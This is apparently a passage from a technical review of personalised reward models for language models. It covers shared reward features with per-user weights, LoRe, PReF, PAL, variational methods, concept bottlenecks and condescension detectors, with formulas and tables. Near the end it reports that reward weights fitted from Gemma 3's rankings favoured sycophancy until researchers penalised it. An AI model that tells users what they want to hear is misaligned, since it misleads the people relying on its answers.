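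The gate tests whether the prior helps on average, so it can stay open even when the prior misleads a particular student. CODuel removed 61% of the excess regret for the profile of a humanities graduate but only 29% for a student retaking the course. For the second student, a competing method that learned each person separately removed 25%, so the prior helped little, though it apparently did no harm. A gate that tested the prior on each student's own session might catch more serious cases, but 24 choices would provide little evidence, and most of the session would be over before the gate acted.

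MAML has no such gate. Hejna and Sadigh expect learning from scratch to beat adaptation when a new task is very different from the old ones, and they leave it to the engineer to recognise such a task. The BLOOM results suggest also checking how much data the new user or language can supply. A starting point helps most when there are a hundred comparisons and may not help at all when there are tens of thousands.

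### Inherited knowledge without names

In one of Hejna and Sadigh's tests with a human teacher, the robot had to close a door. PEBBLE, which used no data from earlier tasks, made progress by slamming the arm into the door. The meta-learned reward encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh present this as a case where pretraining constrained the new reward too much, since the task didn't require the handle. A homeowner might well prefer the gentler method. But nobody had decided that the robot should use handles, and the model doesn't store that preference as a separate item that someone could read, approve or delete.

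With a list of concepts, a person can do all three. C could look at a map of the laptop concept's scores and see that the concept covers the space behind the screen, and FLEX could delete a concept because each had its own line in the list. In a MAML starting point, what the model has learned about laptops is spread over thousands of parameters that also encode everything else it has learned. The user can only object to behaviour, one comparison at a time, and hope that the next inner loop changes the right thing.

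The same difficulty applies to values. Lin and colleagues warn that their method may carry biases, norms and safety standards from well-resourced languages into others, and that it does not guarantee culturally appropriate behaviour. A higher win rate would not reveal such a transfer, especially when the judge is a reward model trained on the same collection of comparisons. Speakers of the new language would have to test replies to find the unwanted norms, and 100 comparisons are unlikely to cover most of them.

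CODuel is easier to inspect because six of its seven weights belong to named teaching styles. An engineer can read a component's centre and see, for example, that it predicts a student will like worked examples and dislike leading questions. The engineer could then correct that one prediction, whereas the evidence gate can only accept or reject the whole prior. This is possible because people wrote the six styles in advance, but it also means that a student who wants a different style can't express that by choosing among them.

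## Shared reward features with a weight for each user

CODuel's developers wrote a short list of teaching styles, but developers can't list everything that people look for in a reply, and neither can most users. The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues learns a shared set of features from many people's choices, then describes each new user by a weight on each feature.

### Learning features and weights together

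For a user h, a prompt x and a reply y, the model uses the familiar weighted sum, r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y). A language model computes φ, with its final layer changed so that it produces d scores for each reply. Training needs ordinary preference comparisons and an anonymous label for the rater who made each one. The software adjusts the network and every rater's weights at the same time to minimise

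L = −Σ log σ(w_h · [φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻)])

where y⁺ is the reply that rater h chose and y⁻ is the other one.

Labels that identify the rater let a reward model learn features that raters disagree about. Suppose half the raters prefer long replies and half prefer short ones. If the model ignores who is choosing, the two groups' preferences cancel out and length has no influence on the reward. With separate weights for each rater, training can lower the loss by making one feature track length, with a positive weight for half the raters and a negative weight for the rest.

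With the network frozen, fitting a new user's weights is a convex logistic regression problem, so the fit can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. A model with 32 features needs 32 weights for each user, while the shared network in these experiments has two billion parameters.

The weights can then steer what a language model writes. Barreto and colleagues had other models write up to 40 replies to each prompt and picked the one with the highest reward for a given simulated user. These picks suited the users better than those made with one reward model shared by all users, and the gap widened with more candidates.

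### Thirteen planted features

The researchers chose the simulated users' preferences themselves so that the true preferences would be known. They wrote 13 formulas for properties of a reply, including its length, share of vowels, share of adverbs and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each user either liked or disliked each property, with equal strength, and always chose the reply with the higher total. This allows 2¹³ = 8,192 different users.

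Without access to the formulas, the model learned 32 features from the choices of 60 simulated raters on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 prompts with pairs of replies. The researchers then adapted it to 500 unseen users.

| Comparisons from each new user | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A single model for everyone was 62.6% accurate. Personalisation did worse than this for users who had answered five questions or fewer, and better once they had answered ten. The figure for 30 answers is uncertain by almost 8 points either way, but it fits the trend.

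Barreto and colleagues also tried fitting personal weights to the single reward model's internal features, which were learned without rater labels. With ten comparisons per user, accuracy was 62.9%, about the same as without personalisation. They conclude that these features don't capture what users disagree about. That is plausible, but the comparison is not quite even, because this version had to fit 1,024 weights per user instead of 32. When they also adapted a small network of three or five layers, accuracy fell to 55% and 52% respectively, and using a hundred comparisons per user barely helped.

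The test favoured the method in two ways. All the unseen users judged replies by the same 13 properties as the raters, so none resembled user C, who cares about something the others ignore. The raters were also simulated, so each could make about 3,200 choices without tiring, for a total of 192,000 in training.

A second test had no planted features and used eight or ten publicly available reward models in place of users. Each of these models reflects the average taste of many real people, and averages tend to agree, so the researchers kept only the pairs on which at least three models differed from the majority. They treated each model in turn as the new user, with 50 comparisons for adaptation. The reward-feature model matched or beat the single model in most cases.

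### Putting the examples in a prompt

A chatbot can also read a user's past choices as text and predict the next one without further training. Barreto and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten of a simulated user's comparisons and asked which option the user would prefer in an eleventh pair. Both did about as well as chance, while the reward-feature model got 70% right from the same number of examples.

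The researchers suggest that the chatbots used their default standard for a good reply, which depends little on vowels or adverbs. A smaller experiment supports this explanation. For a user who preferred the more helpful reply, as rated by GPT-4, Gemini was right 63% of the time without examples and 62% with ten.

The wording of the prompt probably hurt the chatbots' performance. The instructions were to act as an impartial judge of quality and be as objective as possible. The ten choices were described as help in understanding the task, not as the choices of one person whose taste the chatbot should imitate. Both chatbots also date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how well current models would do, especially with a clearer prompt.

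### Why the same raters stop being informative

A developer with a fixed budget for labels has to choose between asking more people and asking the same people more questions. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound that helps with this choice. Suppose m raters give n labels each. Let L_S be a model's average loss on those labels and L_D its average loss over the whole population, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

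|L_D − L_S| ≤ (1/3m) [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ)

V_within measures how much the loss varies across a single user's comparisons, and V_between measures how much the average loss varies across users. Only V_within is divided by n.

This example uses δ = 0.05, which gives g = 3.69, and illustrative values of 0.10 for V_within and 0.02 for V_between. With 100 raters and 100 labels from each, the two variances contribute 0.001 + 0.02 = 0.021, and the bound is (3.69 + √(13.6 + 139.4))/300, or about 0.054. Other ways of collecting labels give the following.

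| Raters | Labels from each | Total labels | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.061 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.054 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.053 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.010 |

With 100 raters, the bound never falls below 0.053, however many labels they give. This is because, as in an opinion poll, the raters are only a sample of the population, and learning their tastes perfectly doesn't reveal how they differ from everyone who wasn't asked. The bound is a guarantee, so the typical gap is smaller. Even with unlimited labels from 100 raters, the gap would have a standard deviation of √(0.02/100), or about 0.014.

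The formula applies to a model chosen before anyone collects the labels. For a model trained on the labels, Barreto and colleagues prove a similar bound, which depends on raters and labels in the same way but has an extra term for the number of models that training could have produced. By the formula, one comparison per rater is best, but one comparison can't determine the 32 weights that the reward-feature model needs for each rater. In practice, each rater has to answer at least a few dozen questions, and any money left over is better spent on new raters.

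V_between also helps to show when personal weights are useful. If all users agree, there is no variation between them to remove, and adding weights only increases the data needed. When they disagree, a single model fits some users well and others badly, which raises both V_between and the lowest loss the model can reach. All of these quantities are averages over users, so they can be good even when predictions for a small group are poor.

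### The same sum with different limits on the weights

Two other groups arrived at almost the same model at about the same time. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea from recommendation systems, where a large table of users and items is often close to the product of two much smaller tables, one for users and one for items. A table can't have a row for every possible text, so LoRe uses a network to compute the features of any text. It fits new users with the features frozen, as Barreto and colleagues do, but requires each user's weights to be zero or more and add up to 1.

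With only one shared feature, this rule prevents the model from representing opposite tastes. Suppose the feature is length, and a long reply scores 0.9 while a short one scores 0.2. A user with a weight of 4 has a reward gap of 2.8 and prefers the long reply with probability 0.94. A user with the opposite taste needs a weight of −4. If negative weights are forbidden, the best available weight for that user is 0, which gives each reply a probability of 0.5. LoRe doesn't allow a weight of 0 either, because each user's weights must add up to 1, so a single weight is 1 for every user.

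Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, who also traced LoRe's published accuracies to a formatting error in its data, demonstrated the problem with 60 simulated users who often wanted opposite things. With one shared feature, LoRe predicted 50.9% of held-out choices and a model with signed weights predicted 89.0%. With two features, LoRe reached 88.8%. It can use length as one feature and brevity as the other, and a user who dislikes long replies then puts all the weight on brevity. (That a single signed feature did so well suggests that these users differed mostly along one line, even though the researchers had built their tastes from ten concepts.)

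LoRe's constraint that weights be non-negative and add up to 1 generally requires only one more feature than signed weights would. Under this constraint, each user is a point inside the shape whose corners are the features, which is a line segment for two features and a triangle for three. A large enough triangle can enclose any group of points on a plane, so three features with LoRe's weights can represent the same users as two with signed weights. The constraint also prevents a handful of answers from producing extreme weights. However, it can fit a new user poorly when their taste is more extreme than that of any training rater, because their point may lie outside the shape.

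Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) present PReF in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. Their method allows weights of either sign, and they concentrate on making training reliable. Because the reward multiplies unknown weights by unknown features, the loss has many local minima, and different random starting points can lead to quite different models. PReF therefore applies singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra, to a table of who preferred which reply, to find the few patterns that best reproduce the table. It starts from these patterns when fitting the features and weights, with a penalty on large weights. The table needs many people to judge the same pairs of replies, which few datasets offer, so the researchers relied mainly on simulated users.

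PReF also chooses each question based on the user's earlier answers. If those answers have already determined the weight on length but not the weight on formality, the most useful next question compares two responses that differ in formality but have similar lengths. On the PRISM dataset, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

The researchers then tried PReF on 28 volunteers, using features learned from simulated users. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons to set their weights, then 15 more between GPT-4o's normal answer and a version adapted to them. They preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is encouraging, but nobody saw an answer adapted to a different volunteer, so some of the gain could have come from changes that almost everyone would like.

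### Prototypes instead of weights on features

A linear weight on length implies that longer is always better or always worse. To represent a user who wants about 150 words, the model needs a feature that peaks there, and it has to learn that feature during training. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by returning to the ideal point model, in which a user prefers whichever option is closer to a personal ideal.

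PAL learns K prototypes, which are typical ideal points, and places each user at a weighted average of them:

a_h = w_h₁p₁ + w_h₂p₂ + … + w_hK p_K

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. In PAL's Model A, a neural network f transforms both the reply and the ideal point, and the user prefers the reply with the smaller value of ‖f(x, y) − f(a_h)‖². As a simplified example without the transformation, suppose one prototype has an ideal length of 50 words and another has an ideal length of 400. A user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 then has an ideal length of 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 400 = 155 words. PAL has to learn only K weights for a new user, whereas Canal and colleagues' ideal point model has to learn every coordinate of the ideal point.

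PAL can't represent a user who wants 600 words, since no average of 50 and 400 is higher than 400. Barreto and colleagues raise this objection, and LoRe has the same limit at its corners.

PAL's Model B lets the ideal depend on the prompt, so a user can want a long answer to a medical question and a short one to a request for the time. It compares a reply with the ideal by multiplying their coordinates and adding the results. Bose and colleagues point out that this makes the reward linear in the user's weights again, so Model B is a special case of their formula.

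### Describing a user by a distribution

All of these methods end up with one best estimate for each user, and they give the same kind of answer after three comparisons as after three hundred. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, represent the user by a probability distribution instead. An encoder network reads a set of the user's comparisons and produces a bell-shaped distribution q over a list of hidden numbers z. A second network, the decoder, takes a reply and a value of z and computes the reward. Training maximises

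E[log p(choices | z)] − β · KL(q ‖ N(0, I))

The first term rewards accurate predictions, averaged over values of z drawn from q. The KL term measures how far q is from a standard bell curve, and subtracting it discourages the encoder from producing a very different q for every user. The trained encoder produces q for a new user in a single pass, without further fitting. A wide q indicates high uncertainty about the user, which helps the system choose what to ask next.

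The decoder can combine z with the reply in any way, so the reward need not be a weighted sum. This flexibility made no visible difference on a benchmark with four known raters, where Barreto and colleagues measured 61.6% for their linear model, compared with the 61.5% that Poddar and colleagues had reported.

The flexibility also lets the decoder learn to ignore z, a failure that Kim and Kim (2026) reported in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The decoder already receives the full text of the prompt and reply, which is enough to predict what most people choose, and the KL term is smallest when z contains no information about the user. The system then reverts to one reward for everyone, though it still looks personalised. Researchers knew of this problem, called posterior collapse, from other models with encoders and decoders, but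 Kim and Kim are the first to report it in preference learning.

They detect it by inventing an opposite for each user who makes the reverse choice in every comparison. If the encoder works, the opposite should get a clearly different z. On a simple dataset of pet preferences, an encoder built on a three-billion-parameter language model passed this test, and the opposite user's average z was close to the original user's with all its signs reversed. With an eight-billion-parameter model, each user and their opposite got the same z. On a more complex dataset with two or four types of user, the types merged into one cluster.

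Kim and Kim's remedy is to include the mirror image in training. They add a penalty of ½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)), where μ is the average z for a user and μ′ is the average for the opposite user. The penalty is 0 when the two point in opposite directions, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 1 when they coincide, as they do after a collapse. Two other changes keep the mirrored information separate as the encoder refines z, and reduce the influence of z when the evidence about a user is weak. In their experiments, the remedy made collapse less severe and improved predictions. The opposite users are only a training device, since few real people prefer the less accurate of two answers.

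### Inferring weights in one pass

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) combines an encoder with the weighted sum. Its method, VRF, turns each of a user's comparisons into a bell-shaped distribution and multiplies the distributions, so more certain evidence counts for more. If one comparison gives a value of 1 with variance 1, and another gives 0 with variance 0.25, the combined estimate is 0.2 with variance 0.2.

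Each shared feature also has a bell-shaped distribution in the same space. VRF measures the distance between the user's distribution and each feature's, using both their centres and their spreads, and gives nearer features more weight. The weights are again non-negative and add up to 1.

When features with substantial weight disagree about a pair of replies, VRF moves its prediction closer to 0.5. Suppose a user has weights of 0.5 on two features, one favouring the first reply by 3 and the other favouring the second by 1. The average gap is 1, which would normally give a probability of 0.73. The variance between the features is 4, so VRF divides the gap by √(1 + 4π/8), or 1.6, and predicts 0.65. This makes sense if the weights are spread out because of uncertainty about the user. But a user who definitely values both features equally would have the same weights, and VRF would adjust its predictions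 for that user just as much after a thousand comparisons.

VRF estimated a new user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for LoRe, PReF and PAL, which have to run an optimisation. These times exclude the time the language model takes to read the user's examples. The difference hardly matters for one user, but Lee and colleagues calculate that a million users would take VRF under 10 minutes and PReF over 30 hours.

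| Method | What describes a user | Reward linear in the user's weights? | Estimate | New user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-feature model | Signed weights | Yes | Point | Fitted |
| LoRe | Non-negative weights that add up to 1 | Yes | Point | Fitted |
| PReF | Signed weights with a penalty on size | Yes | Point, with a margin of error for choosing questions | Fitted |
| PAL, Model A | Mixture of prototypes | No | Point | Fitted |
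| PAL, Model B | Mixture of prototypes that depend on the prompt | Yes | Point | Fitted |
| Variational preference learning | Hidden numbers z | No weights; the decoder is non-linear | Distribution | Inferred in one pass |
| VRF | Distribution, converted into non-negative weights that add up to 1 | Yes | Distribution | Inferred in one pass |

The published comparisons don't settle which design is best. Shenfeld and colleagues tested three of the methods on simulated users with 20 answers each. Their own method, PReF, scored 85 out of 100, variational preference learning 80 and PAL 61. Lee and colleagues used different simulated users with very diverse tastes. For unseen users, their own method, VRF, predicted 95.1% of choices, PAL 89.3%, variational preference learning 86.9% and PReF 81.1%, which reversed the order of the three older methods.

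In Lee and colleagues' test on new users, a single model for everyone was 90.5% accurate, more accurate than LoRe, PReF, PAL and variational preference learning. PReF was 94.4% accurate for the users it was trained on, so it had learned their preferences well but did not fit new users reliably. Comparing these methods with a single model on new users is therefore important when choosing among them.

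### Features that need not be concepts

Very different sets of features can make exactly the same predictions, so the training data don't justify reading each learned feature as something people care about, such as formality or conciseness.

Suppose the true features are conciseness and formality. We can replace them with their sum and difference and adjust the weights to match. A reply that scores 0.8 for conciseness and 0.2 for formality then gets new scores of 1.0 and 0.6, and one that scores 0.3 and 0.9 gets 1.2 and −0.6.

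| | Weights on conciseness and formality | Weights on sum and difference | Reward for first reply | Reward for second reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User D | 2, 1 | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| User E | 0, −2 | −1, 1 | −0.4 | −1.8 |

Both sets of features give the same reward for every reply, so no number of comparisons could show which set is the real one. But user E, who doesn't care about conciseness, has a weight of zero in the original list and no zeros in the new one. An engineer would learn nothing useful from either column of the new weights alone.

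The same holds for any invertible matrix R, since

w · φ = (R⁻ᵀw) · (Rφ)

Shenfeld and colleagues note this freedom to change the features' basis for PReF, and Eldagla and colleagues prove it for their model with signed weights. PReF's penalty on large weights limits how far the features can be stretched, but a rotation leaves the penalty unchanged. LoRe's constraint removes more of the freedom, because most changes of basis would give some user a negative weight. Some freedom usually remains. With three features, for example, more than one triangle can enclose the same users.

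The six numbers that SIRL learns from similarity judgements also have no fixed orientation. This doesn't affect predictions for new users, because weights fitted to either list give the same rewards. But a "weight on feature 3" is meaningful only within one trained model. If the developer retrains the network, feature 3 may measure something else, so every user's stored weights have to be fitted again.

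A user's total reward for a text is the same in every basis, and so is the reward computed from the average of all users' weights. An engineer can therefore test whether a user likes formality by comparing the user's total rewards for texts that differ only in formality, without looking at the columns.

The engineer can also choose an orientation by convention, for example by making the first column the direction of greatest variation. Shenfeld and colleagues did this for PReF, then had GPT-4 read the replies at the two ends of each direction and name it. The names included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which were close to the attributes they had used to build their simulated users. Those users had only seven attributes, each with two clear extremes, and real tastes may not match the directions as closely. A different population could also change which direction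 comes first.

Concept names can be unreliable too. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write pairs of texts illustrating the same six concepts, then used each model's texts to find a direction for each concept inside a reward model. On a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, the two directions for each concept had an average similarity of 0.67. For "repetition" the similarity was −0.25, so the two directions were partly opposite, although both sets of texts looked correct.

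Barreto and colleagues suggest adding handwritten features for agreed measures, such as safety or factual accuracy, to the learned ones. This gives some columns a fixed meaning, but their weights still need to be interpreted carefully. If a learned feature also tracks safety, a user can have a weight of zero on the safety column and still strongly prefer safe replies.

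## Named criteria for judging text, such as condescension

A developer who wants every feature to keep a fixed meaning can choose the concepts by name and teach each one separately, much as FERL does for robots. For "condescending tone", the developer would collect examples and near misses, train a scorer on them, and check it on new topics and speakers. The developer then only has to learn how much weight each user gives the concept. Researchers who study condescension on social media and in the news have already tried most of these steps, and the first difficulty is defining condescension.

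### What annotators looked for

For *TalkDown*, Wang and Potts (2019) collected Reddit exchanges in which one user quoted part of another's comment and used a word such as "condescending" in the reply. Crowdworkers decided whether the reply accused the commenter of being condescending, and did not have to judge the comment itself. In one practice question, the comment was "Once you've been here a while, you'll understand", and the reply complained about its tone. The crowdworkers agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.59, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They found 3,255 accusations in 4,992 exchanges.

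Wang and Potts's condescension labels record what one recipient objected to. A condescending comment that nobody challenged can't be a positive example. It may even be a negative one, because they added random exchanges that contained no word for condescension as negative examples.

Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert (*Don't Patronize Me!*, 2020) studied how news stories describe vulnerable groups, such as refugees and homeless people. They count a passage as condescending if, for example, it invites pity or presents the author's own community as saviours. They note that a harsh account of a terrible situation can sadden readers without being condescending, and they exclude openly hostile text because condescension is outwardly friendly.

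Here the annotators had to judge the text itself, which was harder. Two of them gave the same label to 86% of 10,637 paragraphs, but most paragraphs were clearly not condescending, so chance would produce much of that agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.41, rising to 0.61 without the paragraphs that either annotator marked as borderline. When they sorted the condescending passages into seven types, they agreed least (48%) about "authority voice", which includes advising people about their own situation. This type is probably the closest of the seven to how a chatbot might talk down to someone.

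*PclGPT* (2024) describes a detector trained on both datasets and a Chinese one. Pooling them provides more examples but mixes two definitions of condescension, one covering remarks that someone complained about and the other covering passages that pity a vulnerable group. Neither is quite what users mean when they object to a chatbot explaining elementary terms unasked. For those users, a developer would need new examples, along with near misses such as a blunt correction or a simple explanation that the user had requested.

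### New topics and new speakers

Wang and Potts trained language models to detect comments that had drawn accusations of condescension. They measured success with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. With 20 negative examples for every positive one, their best model scored 0.650 when given only the quoted passage and 0.684 when also given the earlier part of the comment.

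That context still leaves out who is speaking to whom. Wang and Potts point out that a remark can be friendly between friends but condescending from a customer to a shop assistant. They also ran their model on 14 Reddit communities, and its estimated rate of condescension was highest in one devoted to humour, ahead of politics. They suspect that it confused irony and sarcasm with condescension. Nobody had labelled these comments, so the error rate is unknown.

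Perez-Almendros and Schockaert (2022) tested new topics more directly in *Identifying Condescending Language*. They trained a detector on an extended version of the news data, then trained it again without any examples about the group used for testing.

| Group in the test | F1 with all training examples | F1 without examples about this group |
|---|---|---|
| Migrants and immigrants | 0.436 | 0.253 |
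| Homeless people | 0.602 | 0.544 |
| Refugees | 0.504 | 0.540 |
| Women | 0.315 | 0.417 |

The detector had learned some words instead of the concept. The paragraphs about migrants that it recognised only after full training often contained "Dreamers", a name for young immigrants brought to the United States as children. Words associated with women apparently had the opposite effect. The detector seemed to treat them as a sign that a paragraph was not condescending, because about 95% of the training paragraphs that mentioned women were not. The test set contained only 29 condescending paragraphs about migrants and immigrants and 22 about women, so the exact changes are uncertain.

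Perez-Almendros and Schockaert conclude that condescending wording, such as "we have a moral responsibility", carries over to new groups, but condescending content is hard to detect without similar examples. A scorer trained on homework help could fail on medical advice because it has seen no similar examples.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models into 329 named criteria. To judge sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, their grader compares a reply with new replies generated after the user's opinion is removed from the prompt. A developer could adapt this method to test for condescension across different users by sending the same question from a beginner and from an expert, then checking whether the chatbot talks down to either of them.

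Gaebler and colleagues also require that a higher score always means more of one behaviour, so they score feedback that is too harsh separately from feedback that is too soft. Similarly, a scale from "explains too little" to "explains too much" would be hard to weight, because most users want something in the middle.

### From scores to preferences

Once the scorer works, users can share it, each with their own weights. Suppose a student asks why a program crashes. One reply starts by explaining what a variable is and scores 0.7 for condescension and 0.9 for thoroughness. A shorter reply scores 0.1 for condescension and 0.5 for thoroughness. A user with weights of −4 on condescension and 2 on thoroughness gives the longer reply a reward of −1.0 and the shorter one 0.6, and prefers the shorter one with probability 0.83. A user with weights of −0.5 and 2 gives them 1.45 and 0.95, and prefers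 the longer one with probability 0.62.

A concept-bottleneck reward model builds this calculation into a neural network. It first predicts the named scores and then computes the reward from those scores alone. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, define the reward for a reply y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = w(x) · c(x, y)

Here c holds the scores for ten concepts, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and readability. The weights w depend on the prompt, so correctness can matter more for an arithmetic problem than for a poem. They don't depend on the user, as they would need to in a personalised version.

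The model learns from labels of which reply is better overall and labels of which reply shows more of a given concept. It gives each concept score a mean and a variance. If one reply's condescension score has mean 0.8 and variance 0.04, and another's has mean 0.5 and variance 0.05, the difference has mean 0.3 and variance 0.09. The first reply is then more condescending with probability 0.84.

Concept labels are expensive, since ten concepts and 60,000 pairs of replies would require 600,000 judgements. Laguna and colleagues therefore have the software choose which concept to ask about for which pair. Their best rule uses expected information gain:

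gain = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

Each p is the probability, under one plausible version of the model, that the first reply shows more of the concept. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that reaches 1 bit at a probability of 0.5. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts in the opposite order, which would make every gain zero or negative.)

For example, if every version of the model gives a probability of 0.5, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. The two replies may be equally condescending, and an answer would teach the model little. If half the versions give 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but each version's entropy is only 0.47. The gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, because the answer will show which versions are wrong.

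In tests on UltraFeedback, this rule improved the accuracy of the concept scores faster than random questions did. Choosing the concepts with the highest variance made no clear difference. Predictions of overall preference were about equally accurate under every rule, so better concept scores did not make the reward more accurate.

The experiment can't show whether ten named concepts are enough to explain what people want. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, and Laguna and colleagues calculated each overall preference as a weighted sum of those labels, so nothing outside the list could affect it. They also warn that concept bottlenecks can leak. A score called "readability" may come to carry other information that helps predict preferences, making the name misleading.

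### Asking people for their reasons

A user's choice between two replies doesn't reveal whether condescension had anything to do with it. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* describes a method that asks. People choose between two options, say which option they prefer on each feature, and describe in their own words what mattered. Training then minimises

L = (1 − β) L_options + β L_features

One loss applies the Bradley–Terry model to whole options, and the other applies it to single features. The researchers found that weighting the two losses equally (β = 0.5) worked best.

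The method also learns from what people leave out. In one task, participants choose mushrooms. Suppose someone prefers a heavy green mushroom to a light red one and mentions only the colour. The software assumes that weight didn't matter and adds a comparison with a light green mushroom preferred to a heavy red one. If five unmentioned features differ between the options, swapping them in every combination gives 2⁵ − 1 = 31 extra comparisons from one answer.

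In simulations with six features, the full method learned accurate rewards from fewer examples than ordinary comparisons did, especially when only one feature mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task in which people described their preferences in writing, such as wanting few stops. GPT-4 converted each description into a list of relevant features.

The researchers then recruited 36 people in three groups of 12, and each person judged 30 pairs of mushrooms. The first group only compared mushrooms, the second also compared features, and the third did both and described what mattered. The third group's answers produced the most accurate rewards.

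The people who also compared features found the task harder and took longer than the first group. The last group had the most to do but did not differ significantly from the first on either measure. The researchers suggest that describing reasons feels natural, but it is odd that a third task would remove the burden of the second. With 12 people per group, differences between individuals could easily explain the result.

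As in the FERL study, the researchers told participants what mattered, this time by assigning them scoring rules. If a chatbot's reply bothers someone because it is long and condescending, but they only say "too long", the software will treat condescension as irrelevant to that choice.

The researchers acknowledge a further problem with text, which is that nobody can swap the toxicity of two replies and leave everything else unchanged, as they easily could with the weights of two mushrooms. A concept-bottleneck model might help, since software could exchange the condescension scores of two replies without rewriting either one. Neither study tested this.

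### When a language model writes the examples

A developer can save work by having a language model write condescending and respectful versions of the same reply. Eldagla and colleagues used model-written texts to find a direction for each concept in a reward model's internal representations. They took the reward model's average representation of texts showing much of the concept and subtracted its average for texts showing little. Software can then score any reply by how far it lies along that direction. However, the direction depends on which model writes the texts. When two models received identical prompts, the resulting directions had an average similarity of only 0.67.

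The measure of similarity is the cosine, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. The last column of the table illustrates how often two such scorers would agree on which of two replies shows more of the concept. The calculation assumes that replies differ equally in all directions, which is not true of real replies.

| Concept | Cosine between the two directions | Pairs ranked the same way |
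|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.953 | 90% |
| Formatting | 0.930 | 88% |
| Diversity | 0.831 | 81% |
| Fluency | 0.775 | 78% |
| Confidence | 0.758 | 77% |
| Repetition | −0.248 | 42% |

The cosine between the two models' versions of "repetition" is negative, so a user with a negative weight on one version could get replies that the other scores as more repetitive.

Reading the texts had not revealed this problem. When the researchers split one model's examples in half and calculated a direction from each half, the two directions had a cosine of at least 0.85 for every concept, so collecting more examples from the same model would not have revealed it either. Subtracting averages captures everything that differs consistently between the two sets of texts. For instance, one model might make its repetitive texts longer, while the other keeps the length constant.

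A scorer for condescension could go wrong in the same way if one model's examples mostly explain the obvious and another's mostly offer faint praise. Eldagla and colleagues recommend either using one model throughout and reporting which one, or averaging the directions from several. However, an average can hide a conflict between directions. The average of the two repetition directions would have a cosine of 0.61 with each, which looks acceptable. It is safer to test whether the scorer correctly ranks examples labelled by people, ideally including the user who will rely on it.

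How closely a concept direction aligns with reward also depends on the reward model that processes the example texts. *reward-lens* (2026) reports the cosine between six such directions and the direction in which a model's reward rises. The cosine was as high as 0.340 in the reward model Skywork but no higher than 0.080 in ArmoRM. A developer who changes reward models can keep the example texts but must recompute the directions and refit the weights.

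### What a list of names leaves out

Inspecting the weights on named criteria can reveal mistakes. Gaebler and colleagues had language models rank replies according to Anthropic's principles, then fitted a weight to each criterion. With Gemma 3's rankings, the weight on sycophancy was positive, although the principles discourage sycophancy. The researchers replaced this weight with a penalty. After training, the model's ratings of a poem or a mathematical solution depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. If the criteria had been learned features instead, sycophancy could have been spread over several unnamed ones.

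Leaving a distinction out of the criteria can even be useful. In another test, Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models learned the bias and passed it on. The named criteria measured whether a reply treated men and women differently but not which of them it favoured, so a reward based on those criteria could hardly learn the stereotype.

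Criteria with different names can overlap heavily. Eldagla and colleagues calculated that the directions for eleven named concepts were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The directions for "safety" and "values" had a cosine of 0.98, so letting a user weight them separately would give almost no extra choice.

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) provides the best evidence on named criteria for individual people. The researchers had a language model list reasons for choosing one option over another and condense them into ten named dimensions. Nearly 900 people then made 20 choices each, half of them about moral dilemmas and half about films. Personal weights on the named dimensions predicted choices more accurately than weights on ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The named dimensions also did at least as well as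 the ten directions along which the options varied most. However, the study did not compare them with features learned from raters' disagreements, like those of Barreto and colleagues, which would be a stronger baseline.

After each choice, the software also showed some participants what it had inferred, such as that they liked emotional depth, and let them edit it.

| Change in accuracy from people's edits | Moral dilemmas | Films |
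|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove each inference | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Choose a level from "skip" to "love" | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

People preferred the edited profile of their tastes in all four cases, including the one where editing did not improve predictions. So a user's approval of a list of named preferences is weak evidence that the list is accurate.

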